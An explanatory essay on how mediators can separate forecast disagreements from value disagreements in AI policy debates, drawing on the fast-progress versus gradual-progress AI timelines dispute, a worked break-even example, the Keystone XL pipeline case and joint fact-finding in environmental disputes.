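# Structured methods for settling AI policy disputes when the parties expect different futures

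## The two forecasts behind many AI policy disputes

People who disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often disagree first about what AI will do. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, after which their abilities would grow very quickly. Others expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. A law that seems urgent to people who expect a sudden jump seems pointless or even harmful to people who expect slow adoption, and the argument stays unresolved because each side judges the law against a different future. Planners of dams, waste sites and power plants have faced the same problem for decades. They often have to decide while the parties still disagree about how much water a river will carry or how much electricity a region will need, and they have developed procedures for doing so.

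A party's *baseline* is what it expects to happen if nobody adopts the proposed policy. A *baseline dispute* is a disagreement that would largely end if the parties shared one forecast. For example, two towns might disagree about a flood wall only because one expects the river to rise by a metre and the other by ten centimetres. If they agreed on the figure, most of the dispute would end. Other disputes would continue because the parties want different things. A *deadlock* occurs when the parties reach no decision because each side rejects the assumptions behind the other's proposal. During a deadlock, events take the course they would have taken without the policy, which is what the parties disagree about.

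### The fast-progress view

The best-known version of the fast-progress view comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the group's narrative forecast, predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The narrative covers several years and has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. The title refers to the year in which the group then thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, was most likely to arrive. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later because they also gave some probability to much slower progress.

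The forecast depends on AI automating AI research. Companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments. If the models become good enough to do most of that work, the next generation arrives sooner and does the work better, which shortens the wait for the generation after it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its July 2025 reply to critics, the AI Futures Project expected the loop to begin within two to ten years.

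The argument holds even if hospitals and ministries adopt AI slowly. It only requires the AI companies to use the new models quickly, and they face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone. It also doesn't require a sudden jump in automation. The group agrees with its critics that automation will rise gradually, and compares the rise to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

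People with this baseline want to slow the leading developers down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan under which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks) would not arrive until 2040. This is a slowdown only by the group's own standards, since the economy would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should also open up everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. In November 2026 the group followed up with proposals for companies to disclose, in a way others can verify, how they divide their computing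 power, and for controlling the pace of AI by reallocating that power.

### The gradual-progress view

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor published the main statement of the gradual-progress view in April 2025, the same month as the scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that the transformative effects of AI would take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not imply that the effects will be small.

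They describe AI changing society in a series of steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Companies then build products on it, people and firms decide whether to use the products, and finally organisations, professions and laws adapt to them. Each step can only go so fast, and faster invention does not remove the limits on later steps. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. They gave recursive self-improvement little space for the same reason, since an AI system that improved its own design would still face bottlenecks outside itself. So the answer to the question that Kokotajlo's group treats as the crux would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds.

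Part of the dispute is over how to interpret AI adoption so far. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health-records company, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They considered it typical of high-stakes uses, where safety concerns limit AI adoption. The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest adopters determine the pace, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are compatible, since many people can adopt a tool quickly while it changes only a small amount of work. They don't show how long that amount will stay small.

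The two also make an argument about safety, but a reader can accept their economic argument without it. They think people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. They therefore favour reducing uncertainty and building resilience, by which they mean spreading defences across society so that it can absorb shocks. They warned in 2025 that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* applies this warning to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in few hands, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

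### Where the two views stand in late 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. At the end of 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up research and programming, at roughly 17% of the predicted level. The group attributed part of that gap to its starting estimate, which it had made before a study found that AI slowed programmers down. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction and has since overtaken it.

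Forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

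Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model settings had given that less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than keep the best human researchers and have no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their 2027 forecast is a baseline because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Based on it, they recommend an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement.

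Narayanan and Kapoor offered their 2025 essay as the median outcome but attached no probabilities to it, so less of it can be scored. Their emphasis has since shifted. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, though he did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and announced a new research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by AI agents,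 which suggested that the agents could not yet do open-ended research.

That result and METR's can both be right. Kapoor and his colleagues say that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where anyone can easily check success, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. People disagree about how much the gap matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the original scenario's task lengths with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The scenario's lengths were more than 110 times too long for both companies. This is evidence against the scenario's account of what AI can do on messy work, but weaker evidence against the claim that research is speeding up, which METR estimated separately.

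Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even from fast-improving AI. This means that the evidence Kokotajlo's group finds most alarming doesn't count against the view, but also that only years of data on jobs, firms and institutions could confirm it.

Many informed people hold views between those of the two groups. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that a serious plan was needed at either probability. Members of the two groups have also written a joint essay on what they agree about.

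### One rule, two verdicts

A hypothetical law shows how much can depend on the forecast. Suppose a legislature considers requiring companies to get a licence before training any AI model above a certain size, and regulators need nine months to examine each application.

The law looks prudent on the fast-progress baseline. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and AI that can do all white-collar work may follow within months, nine months could cover most of the period in which people can still check whether the systems do what their makers intend. The licence also applies at the right stage, because the danger builds up inside the companies before they release anything. Delaying a few products does little harm compared with the risk of losing control of AI.

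The same law looks wasteful on the gradual-progress baseline. A nine-month wait for a new model hardly matters if hospitals and firms need decades to absorb it, but regulators would assign scarce staff to training runs although, on this view, benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use. Large companies could afford to apply more easily than small ones. The banks, hospitals and utilities that need stronger defences would be no better prepared.

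The two sides in this example could disagree even if they want safe AI and wide benefits in the same proportions. Negotiating over the details would not help much. Cutting the wait to three months would leave too little time for checks if one forecast is right, and the law would still regulate the wrong stage if the other is right. A legislature that listened to both sides could easily pass nothing.

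A rule aimed at a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people in the process, might fare better. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that such a loop is arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. It is also the event that Kokotajlo's group fears most. Parties with very different expectations about whether or when something will happen can sometimes agree on what to do if it does.

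Planners reached similar bargains, and found other ways to proceed despite a contested forecast, in disputes over dams, waste sites, fisheries, water and energy. Five methods grew out of that work. In joint fact-finding, opposed parties together frame the questions, choose the experts and interpret the results. In multi-criteria decision analysis, they score the options on several criteria, weight the criteria and compare the totals. In joint scenario building, they write several internally consistent accounts of the future without claiming that any is the most likely. In robust planning, planners test each option against many futures and prefer those that do acceptably in most of them. In a trigger agreement, the parties settle beforehand which measurable event will set off which action.

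## Telling a disagreement about forecasts from one about values

Most of the five methods work best when the parties disagree about what will happen. They help less when the parties want different things, although multi-criteria decision analysis at least records those preferences as weights. A mediator therefore needs to find out early which kind of dispute it is. The parties often can't say, because people arguing over a law tend to mix together what they expect to happen, what they think the law would do and what they care about.

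It helps to separate disagreements about forecasts from disagreements about values. Parties may have different forecasts of what would happen without the policy, how much the policy would change that, and what drawbacks it would have. They may also disagree about how good or bad each outcome would be and how much of one they would give up to get another.

The law discussed earlier, which would require a licence before a company trains a large AI model, raises questions about both forecasts and values. Whether AI will soon automate AI research is a question about the baseline. Whether nine months of checks would catch a dangerous model, or only push the training to another country, is a question about the effect of the policy. How long a country should wait for useful products to reduce a small chance of catastrophe is a question about value, which forecasting cannot answer.

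*Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper on planning for climate change, uses a similar list to define deep uncertainty. Under its definition, deep uncertainty exists when parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that relate the main forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the outcomes. These "models" cover both the baseline and the policy's effect, since engineers may use one model of a river to predict a flood and to estimate how much a wall would help. For settling disputes it is better to keep the two apart, because a party can accept the baseline forecast in full and still think the policy would fail.

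### An invented example

Suppose the future will be either fast or slow. Without a rule, the fast future causes harm costing 100 and the slow one costs nothing. A proposed rule costs 10 in either future and cuts the harm in the fast future to 20. Party A gives the fast future a 30% chance and party B gives it 5%. They agree on all the other figures.

To find the expected cost of an option, multiply its cost in each future by the chance of that future and add the results. Without the rule, A expects a cost of 0.30 × 100 = 30. With it, A expects 10 + 0.30 × 20 = 16, so A wants the rule. B expects 0.05 × 100 = 5 without the rule and 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 11 with it, so B opposes the rule. Neither has made a mistake, and they would judge any given outcome the same way.

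The break-even probability is the chance p of the fast future at which the two options are equally good. Here, that happens when 100p = 10 + 20p, so p = 12.5%. Anyone who accepts the other figures should want the rule if they think the chance is above 12.5% and oppose it if they think the chance is below that. Dividing the cost of the rule (10) by the harm it would prevent in the fast future (80) gives the same answer.

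Two other parties, C and D, share A's forecast but still oppose the rule. C thinks companies would evade it, so it would reduce the harm only to 80. D agrees that the rule would work but values the freedom and products people would lose at 30, more than A does.

| Party | Chance of fast future | Harm left with the rule | Cost of the rule | Expected cost without the rule | Expected cost with the rule | Break-even probability |
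|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 16 | 12.5% |
| B | 5% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 12.5% |
| C | 30% | 80 | 10 | 30 | 34 | 50% |
| D | 30% | 20 | 30 | 30 | 36 | 37.5% |

A legislature that counted votes would see three opponents of the rule. Adopting A's forecast would win over B, but not C, who needs evidence about enforcement, or D, who might accept a less restrictive rule. A strong enough forecast can still override these differences. If all four parties believed the fast future had a 60% chance, they would all want the rule, though C only barely.

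### Two tests

In the swap test, the mediator asks each party whether they would change their preferred policy if they adopted the other side's forecast. A and B would both answer yes, so they have a baseline dispute. A and C already share a forecast, so the baseline can't be the source of their dispute, and the mediator can ask about enforcement instead. The test needs no numbers, so people can use it in an ordinary meeting.

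The mediator has to ask both sides the question, because their answers can differ. Suppose a party E has B's 5% forecast and D's dislike of the rule. At A's 30%, E would still oppose the rule, expecting a cost of 36 with it and 30 without. But A would drop the rule at E's 5%. The two would agree if they shared any forecast below 12.5% or above 37.5%, and would still disagree if they shared one in between.

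The break-even test checks whether the parties' probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. Two parties who gave the fast future probabilities of 20% and 60% would both want the rule, despite their very different forecasts. The first would expect a cost of 20 without the rule and 14 with it, and the second would expect 60 and 22. Reconciling their forecasts would not change the decision. Parties at 10% and 15% have much closer forecasts but would vote against each other, although each would expect the wrong choice to add only 2 to the cost.

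In a similar case from the AI debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities for an early intelligence explosion, yet both wanted a serious plan. They still had to agree on what the plan should contain, and each proposal has its own break-even probability. A less burdensome rule would have a lower break-even probability, so even A and B might both accept it.

The break-even test depends on the parties accepting the same costs and effects, or at least stating their own. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. Many people would accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid that risk, so they will want the rule at a lower probability than the break-even one. Two parties can therefore agree on the forecast, the rule and the harm, and disagree only about how much risk is tolerable. That is a disagreement about values, though it is easily mistaken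 for one about forecasts when the debate is full of percentages.

### The Keystone XL pipeline

For years the fight over the Keystone XL pipeline looked like a baseline dispute. TransCanada, a Canadian company, applied in 2008 and again in 2012 to build the pipeline, which would carry crude oil from Alberta's oil sands towards refineries on the US Gulf Coast. Because it would cross the border, the State Department had to decide whether it served the national interest. In June 2013 President Obama said the pipeline would serve the national interest only if it did not significantly worsen carbon pollution, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Keystone XL*.

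Whether the Keystone XL pipeline would increase greenhouse gas emissions depended on what would happen without it. In its final environmental review, published in January 2014, the State Department estimated that producing, refining and burning the pipeline's 830,000 barrels a day would emit the equivalent of 147 to 168 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the refineries would otherwise process other heavy crude, the pipeline would add only 1.3 to 27.4 million tonnes a year, and the top figure equals the annual emissions of 5.7 million cars. If the same oil would leave Alberta by another route anyway, the pipeline would add very little. The department chose this last baseline and concluded that approving or refusing the pipeline was unlikely to change the rate of extraction significantly.

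The State Department expected the oil to travel by rail if it refused the permit. Rail cost more, but at the oil prices the department projected, producers could pay the difference and still make a profit. Coleman recounted on the law blog ABlawg that the Environmental Protection Agency criticised the draft review's treatment of rail in April 2013, and that the State Department expanded its analysis in response.

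Levi, in *The Most Important Part of the Keystone XL Environmental Impact Statement*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that the conclusion would fail only under two conditions. Other new pipelines would have to keep failing, since otherwise the oil would travel through those. The long-run price of oil would also have to be between about $65 and $75 a barrel, where the added cost of rail would make some projects unprofitable. At higher prices producers could absorb that cost, and at lower prices most new projects would be unprofitable with or without the pipeline.

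The price band worked like the break-even probability in the invented example. Someone who expected oil at $110 and someone who expected it at $45 should both have concluded that the pipeline would make little difference to extraction. Levi thought a price inside the band was even less likely than the department did, because if a shortage of pipelines and trains kept much Canadian oil in the ground, the world price would rise and make some Canadian projects profitable again.

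Then the price of oil fell from about $98 a barrel in January 2014 to a low of $38 in August 2015. In February 2015, just after oil had traded below $50, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the State Department that the department's conclusion rested largely on price projections. The EPA asked it to give more weight to the low-price case, while acknowledging that the outcome depended on long-term prices rather than short-term swings. The EPA's point about uncertainty was sound, but the fall alone did not show that the pipeline would raise production, since a lasting price of $50 is also outside the band.

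Each side interpreted the letter in its own favor. TransCanada's chief executive, Russ Girling, rejected the inference that the pipeline would increase production at lower oil prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *TransCanada challenges EPA's comments on Keystone XL SEIS* (2015). In *EPA Paves Way for President to Reject Keystone XL Pipeline* (2015), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, said there should be no more doubt that Obama must reject the project. The group also objected to the threat to land and water, which did not depend on the price of oil.

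Some critics disputed the pipeline's effect as well as the baseline. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the finances of fossil fuels, calculated that the pipeline's cost advantage over rail, which it put at more than $8, would itself make enough extra projects break even to fill the pipeline. Its *Key Resources* presents this as a reply to the State Department. Better price forecasts could have narrowed the disagreement, but the parties would still have had to agree on how producers decide whether to invest.

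The later decisions on the Keystone XL pipeline are the best evidence of what kind of dispute it was. In November 2015 the Obama administration refused the permit, although the State Department still thought the pipeline alone was unlikely to affect extraction much. Secretary of State John Kerry's main reason was that approval would undermine American leadership on climate change. In March 2017 the Trump administration granted the permit on the basis of the same 2014 review, with no new data or analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Trump administration gave more weight to energy security and economic development. It also argued that approval would no longer damage American climate objectives because many countries had since announced their own climate plans.

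So the official baseline hardly moved while the decision reversed. The swap test suggests the same thing. Levi expected a small emissions effect, but wrote that even a larger one would not justify rejection, because economics and foreign relations mattered too. Kerry refused the permit without claiming that the pipeline would lead to much more oil extraction. For people like them, agreement on the price of oil would have removed one argument without settling the dispute.

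The courts then distinguished between facts and priorities. In *Indigenous Environmental Network et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana cancelled the 2017 decision. Judge Brian Morris found that the market analysis had been adequate in 2014, but that it assumed oil at $100 to $140 a barrel over twenty years, so the department had to revisit it after the price fell. He accepted that the department could give energy security more weight than it had in 2015, but held that it could not discard its earlier factual findings without a reasoned explanation.

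Morris also ruled that the department had not needed to settle on one baseline. Opponents objected that it had described several versions of a future without the pipeline, including three that relied on rail in different ways. Another judge had held, in a dispute over a forest plan, that only one baseline could exist. Morris allowed several because nobody could be sure what would happen without the pipeline. An agency in that court could therefore proceed without choosing a single forecast, provided that it kept its analysis up to date.

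The U.S. State Department's *Draft Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement* (2019) for the Keystone XL pipeline included a new market analysis. President Biden shut the project down in 2021. In August 2026, eighteen years after the first application, President Trump was talking about it again (Desai, *Why is Trump talking about the Keystone XL pipeline?*, 2026).

### How far AI disputes are about baselines

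Many people who write about AI policy believe that its disputes are mostly about facts. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet?, argues that debates which look like clashes of values often rest on unstated assumptions about the future. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. The same year, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth. People with such different expectations will find each other's proposals baffling.

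The essay lists five questions behind AI policy disputes, only some of which concern the baseline. The baseline questions are how soon AI will have a large impact and whether a catastrophe could come without warning. Whether countries can cooperate on AI is mainly about the effect of a policy. Whether the world would be safer with one dominant power or several depends partly on whether AI will favour attack or defence, and partly on how much anyone would trust a single authority. The last question, whether AI systems should have rights, may never have a factual answer, as the author acknowledges.

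The third question shows how people can share a forecast but recommend opposite policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that AI was on course for human-level generality by 2027, argued that the United States and its allies should race ahead and negotiate later from strength. He thought any arms control agreement would be unstable, because a lead of a few months could be decisive. *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal, calls for an international oversight system to avert the threat of extinction. Both positions assume that AI will become extremely powerful, so evidence of faster progress would make each side more urgent without bringing them closer to agreement.

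Arguments about AI safety bills mix disagreements about forecasts and values. Dean Ball, a critic of California's SB 1047, objected that it would set a precedent of regulating new technologies based on almost entirely speculative risks. Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, defended such bills by arguing that it is useful to prevent harms before they happen. They probably disagree about whether clear evidence of danger will arrive in time for governments to act on it. They may also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, which people can do even when they agree on every probability.

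*Framing the Challenge*, from the centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at RAND, an American research organisation, lists timelines, capabilities, risks and definitions as frequent points of disagreement. RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. It proposes two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful agency, and rival powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. People who expect AGI at very different dates could accept both conditions, so the proposal seeks agreement on outcomes more than on forecasts.

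Fudan University's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a summary of the RAND work, describes one camp that insists on rapid AI progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. This division differs from the one between the fast-progress and gradual-progress views, because a person in either of Fudan's camps could expect a superhuman AI researcher next year.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasts can be separated so neatly from values. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe the two main positions as worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence, predictions and "(possibly) values" reinforce one another. They also call their own view as much a prescription as a prediction, because they think people and institutions can still choose between very different futures. This complicates the idea of a baseline,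 because anyone who adopts a forecast that assumes institutions will act sensibly has also accepted a view of what institutions ought to do.

The claim that AI disputes are *mainly* about baselines is therefore too strong. It fits the argument over whether to license the training of large models, where a change of forecast could change a reasonable person's vote, but it is a poor fit for the argument over whether to race or cooperate. Most of the support for the claim comes from people who take part in the debates and argue from examples. A survey could test it by asking people for their forecasts, their priorities and their views on how a specific rule would work, then measuring which of these best predicts support for the rule.

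### When people choose forecasts that suit them

People's forecasts might predict their support for a rule very well without causing it. People may start from a policy they like, because of their interests or values, and come to believe the forecast that justifies it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. If it is common, the swap test is misleading, because a party might sincerely say that a new forecast would change its mind, and then find another reason for the same policy once the forecast changed. *Am I Stronger Yet?* concedes that motivated reasoning explains some of the disagreement about whether a catastrophe could arrive without warning.

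Experiments on cultural cognition, the tendency to judge facts by how well they fit the values of one's own group, support the objection. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described fictional scientists with strong credentials to a sample of Americans, varying each scientist's position on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. People were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his position matched the one that people who shared their cultural values tended to hold. Kahan and other colleagues later found that the people who were best with numbers disagreed most along political lines about the same gun control data, so more information does not necessarily bring such people to agree.

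In the Keystone XL dispute, too, each group believed the forecast that favoured the outcome it wanted. The Congressional Research Service reported that the oil industry and the Canadian and Albertan governments supported the State Department's analysis, while opponents questioned its assumptions about prices, rail costs and regulation.

A match between forecasts and policy preferences does not show which came first. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely has good reason to want strict rules, so the same match would appear if everyone reasoned perfectly. An interested party also doesn't always have a reason to favor the same forecast. An AI company has a reason to predict fast progress when it is raising money and slow progress when a legislature is considering a licensing law. Some forecasters have also revised their views against expectation. Kokotajlo's group has moved its dates in both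 directions, which is some evidence that it follows the data. This is weak evidence about its policy views, though, because its estimates probably stayed above the break-even probability of the policies it supports.

A mediator can also ask each party to say in advance what evidence would change its policy. The State Department came close to doing this in January 2014, when it published the range of prices in which its conclusion would no longer hold. The price then fell through and below that range, and people argued over what the fall meant because nobody had agreed how long a price had to last or what the department would do in response. If a party refuses to name any observation that would change its policy, or names one that could never occur, that suggests its position doesn't depend on its forecast.

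Motivated reasoning also makes the order of the discussion important, because a party that knows which forecast favours its policy has a reason to fight for that forecast. Kalra and colleagues warned that processes which require agreement on assumptions first are vulnerable to bias and gridlock, and proposed comparing the options under many assumptions before seeking agreement. Where the parties do need a common set of facts, Kahan's experiment suggests that they should choose the experts together, before knowing what the experts will find, because people tend to judge an expert by the expert's conclusion.

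## Joint fact-finding

The core of joint fact-finding is that the parties choose experts together. Environmental mediators developed the procedure because each side usually hired its own experts and discounted the other side's.

Opposing sides have long brought their own experts to policy disputes. In 1739, people living near Dock Creek in Philadelphia petitioned their legislators about the tanneries that dumped waste into the water, and the tanneries filed their own petition. Benjamin Franklin wrote articles about the health risks and argued that the tanneries should move. The industry's experts replied that moving would disrupt trade and that the tanneries could regulate themselves. Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007) tell this story in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* to show how little has changed. Experts who interpret the same data differently still undercut each other's influence, and anyone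 who wants to prevent a decision can cite their disagreement as a reason to wait.

Two sides can present conflicting evidence without either one lying. According to the MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding*, a technical question almost always allows several approaches and the results are uncertain, so each party can use the data that suit it best.

### How the procedure works

A joint fact-finding needs a neutral mediator and a convener, usually the government agency that will make the decision. Karl and colleagues divide the process into six steps, and Adler's *A User's Guide to Effective Joint Fact Finding* (2014) divides it into eight, but they describe much the same process.

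The mediator first finds out whether the parties will take part in good faith. Mostashari's *Building the Role of Science in Environmental Policy Processes* suggests interviewing each party about its interests, the information it holds, any position it has already taken and who has the authority to negotiate for it. The mediator also asks which outsiders could wreck the result. CAO is the ombudsman that handles complaints about projects backed by the World Bank Group's private-sector arms. Its guide for mediators, *Joint Fact-Finding*, suggests also asking whether trusted findings would help to resolve the dispute, whether independent experts exist and whether anyone can pay for them. The swap test belongs at this stage too, because if a party would keep its policy under any forecast, it is cheaper to learn that before hiring anyone.

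Next, the parties turn the dispute into questions that research can answer. The choice of questions matters because a study of only the risks will tend to make any project look bad. Mostashari's example is a wind farm proposed for Nantucket Sound, off Cape Cod, where the parties could agree to study the benefits of clean energy alongside the risks. Research can establish how many turbines people would see from the shore, how tall they would look and how many lights would show, but not whether they would spoil the view. The parties can then negotiate over the number, height and lighting of the turbines. Peyser's *Joint Fact Finding for Public Involvement in Wind-Permitting Decisions* also proposes the procedure for this project, as an alternative to the public involvement in an ordinary environmental review.

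The parties then choose the experts. Each side can propose candidates and object to the other's. In a confidential case that CAO mediated, the parties had contradictory studies on whether noise from a company's operations was affecting people nearby. They first let one party choose an expert, assuming that the expert would be objective, but neither side was satisfied with the work. They then proposed several candidates and chose a team together, and that team's findings helped them reach an agreement. The company hired the second team on the condition that the process stayed transparent and the experts stayed independent.

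Before the research begins, the parties also agree on the methods and on how the experts will report uncertainty, because once people know the results, they can see which method favours whom. Mostashari advises the parties to agree on an acceptable range of uncertainty and to test a wide range of sensible assumptions. This testing, called sensitivity analysis, shows which assumptions change the answer. The parties should also settle whether the findings will be binding, whether they will be public, and what to do if two data sets conflict.

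The experts consult the parties while they work, and after delivering their results they join everyone else in discussing what the findings mean. The mediator often drafts a single text that all sides edit. Where they can't agree, the text sets out the different interpretations. Karl and colleagues think that the scientists should discuss the policy implications but probably shouldn't argue for a particular policy.

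Finally, the parties use the shared findings to negotiate. They agree on criteria, use them to compare the options, and look for a package that an overwhelming majority can support. The convener still makes the decision, but Karl and colleagues consider the process unacceptable unless the convener agrees to receive a written statement from the group and to answer for any decision not to follow it. They also require that all the main groups help frame the inquiry and that the participants choose the mediator.

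### How it differs from other ways of settling technical disputes

In peer review, independent specialists check a study that somebody else designed. They may find mistakes, but the study still answers its original question, even if that question matters to only one side. Reviewers' judgements of the same research can also vary considerably, according to *Resolving Disputes over Science in Natural Resource Agency Decisionmaking* (Ruell, Burkardt and Clark, 2010), a review for two US government agencies.

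An expert panel weighs the available evidence and advises the decision-maker, sometimes with large effect. In 1989 a National Academy of Sciences panel contradicted the government's scientists about the environmental effects of offshore oil and gas, and a presidential moratorium on federal lease sales outside the Gulf of Mexico followed. But the opposing parties don't normally choose the panel or write its questions, so whoever loses can call it unbalanced.

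In the 1970s, scholars debated a proposal for a science court, in which scientists from each side would argue before a panel of experts. The panel would rule on the facts and leave questions of value to the decision-makers. Critics objected that the contest would encourage each side to withhold inconvenient evidence, and that a ruling would be hard to overturn if new evidence appeared. They also doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly. Joint fact-finding doesn't have to pick a winner, because the final text can include the disagreements.

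Joint fact-finding most resembles the professional forum, in which scientists aligned with each party work with neutral scientists towards a consensus, but it brings in the parties themselves. In practice the two can overlap. In 1998 CALFED, a group of federal and state agencies trying to restore the estuary where California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet, needed a plan for using less water on farms. Earlier talks had collapsed. The mediation firm CONCUR let the interested parties nominate scientists and help write the questions. Five scientists then met for two and a half days and recommended moving from a list of best practices to a system of incentives. Adler credits what appears to be the same panel with providing the basis for $100 million in grants and loans.

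### A flood project in San Jose and a paper mill in Maine

Joint fact-finding worked as its designers intended in the Guadalupe River flood project in San Jose, California. Congress approved flood controls for the city's downtown in 1986. Ten years later, a local conservation agency gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Water Act, arguing that the project did not do enough to offset its damage to the river. Two fishing groups joined the agency. All three said they would rather negotiate, and in 1997 they formed a group with the project's four sponsors.

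The group first agreed on what any plan had to achieve, including at least as much flood protection as the existing design. Some members were engineers, but others were policy specialists who struggled with the technical material, so the members nominated experts to a subcommittee. The sponsors paid for the mediators and an outside consultant, but the mediators and consultant answered to the whole group. Within seven months the experts had compared the options and set out what remained uncertain about water flow and temperature. The parties agreed on a plan, ratified it in July 1998 and set up a team to monitor and adjust it.

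A dispute in northern Oxford County, Maine, went less well. In the early 1990s, people in four towns with 15,000 residents in total began to suspect that a paper mill was causing cancer. The mill employed about 35% of the region's workers. A Boston television programme called the area "Cancer Valley". Some residents blamed the mill for relatives' deaths, while others feared the accusation would ruin the local economy. In 1994, residents formed a coalition with state and federal environmental agencies. The federal agency paid for it because nobody would have trusted a process funded by the mill.

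The coalition followed the procedure carefully, rejecting candidate experts who had not fully disclosed their interests, and eventually agreed on an epidemiologist. Members then found that some wanted to know whether the towns had more cancer than the rest of the state, while others wanted to know what was causing it. They settled on the first question. A member with experience in epidemiology, who represented the groups interested in causes, helped to persuade the others.

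When the results arrived, the members disagreed about what they meant, and so did the outside reviewers they consulted. The technical subcommittee finally issued a report that nine of its ten members supported, with a range of interpretations, and the tenth wrote a letter explaining his concerns. The coalition never established whether the towns had a cancer cluster or whether the mill was to blame. The towns' small size was probably part of the difficulty, since the number of cancers in a small population varies a good deal by chance.

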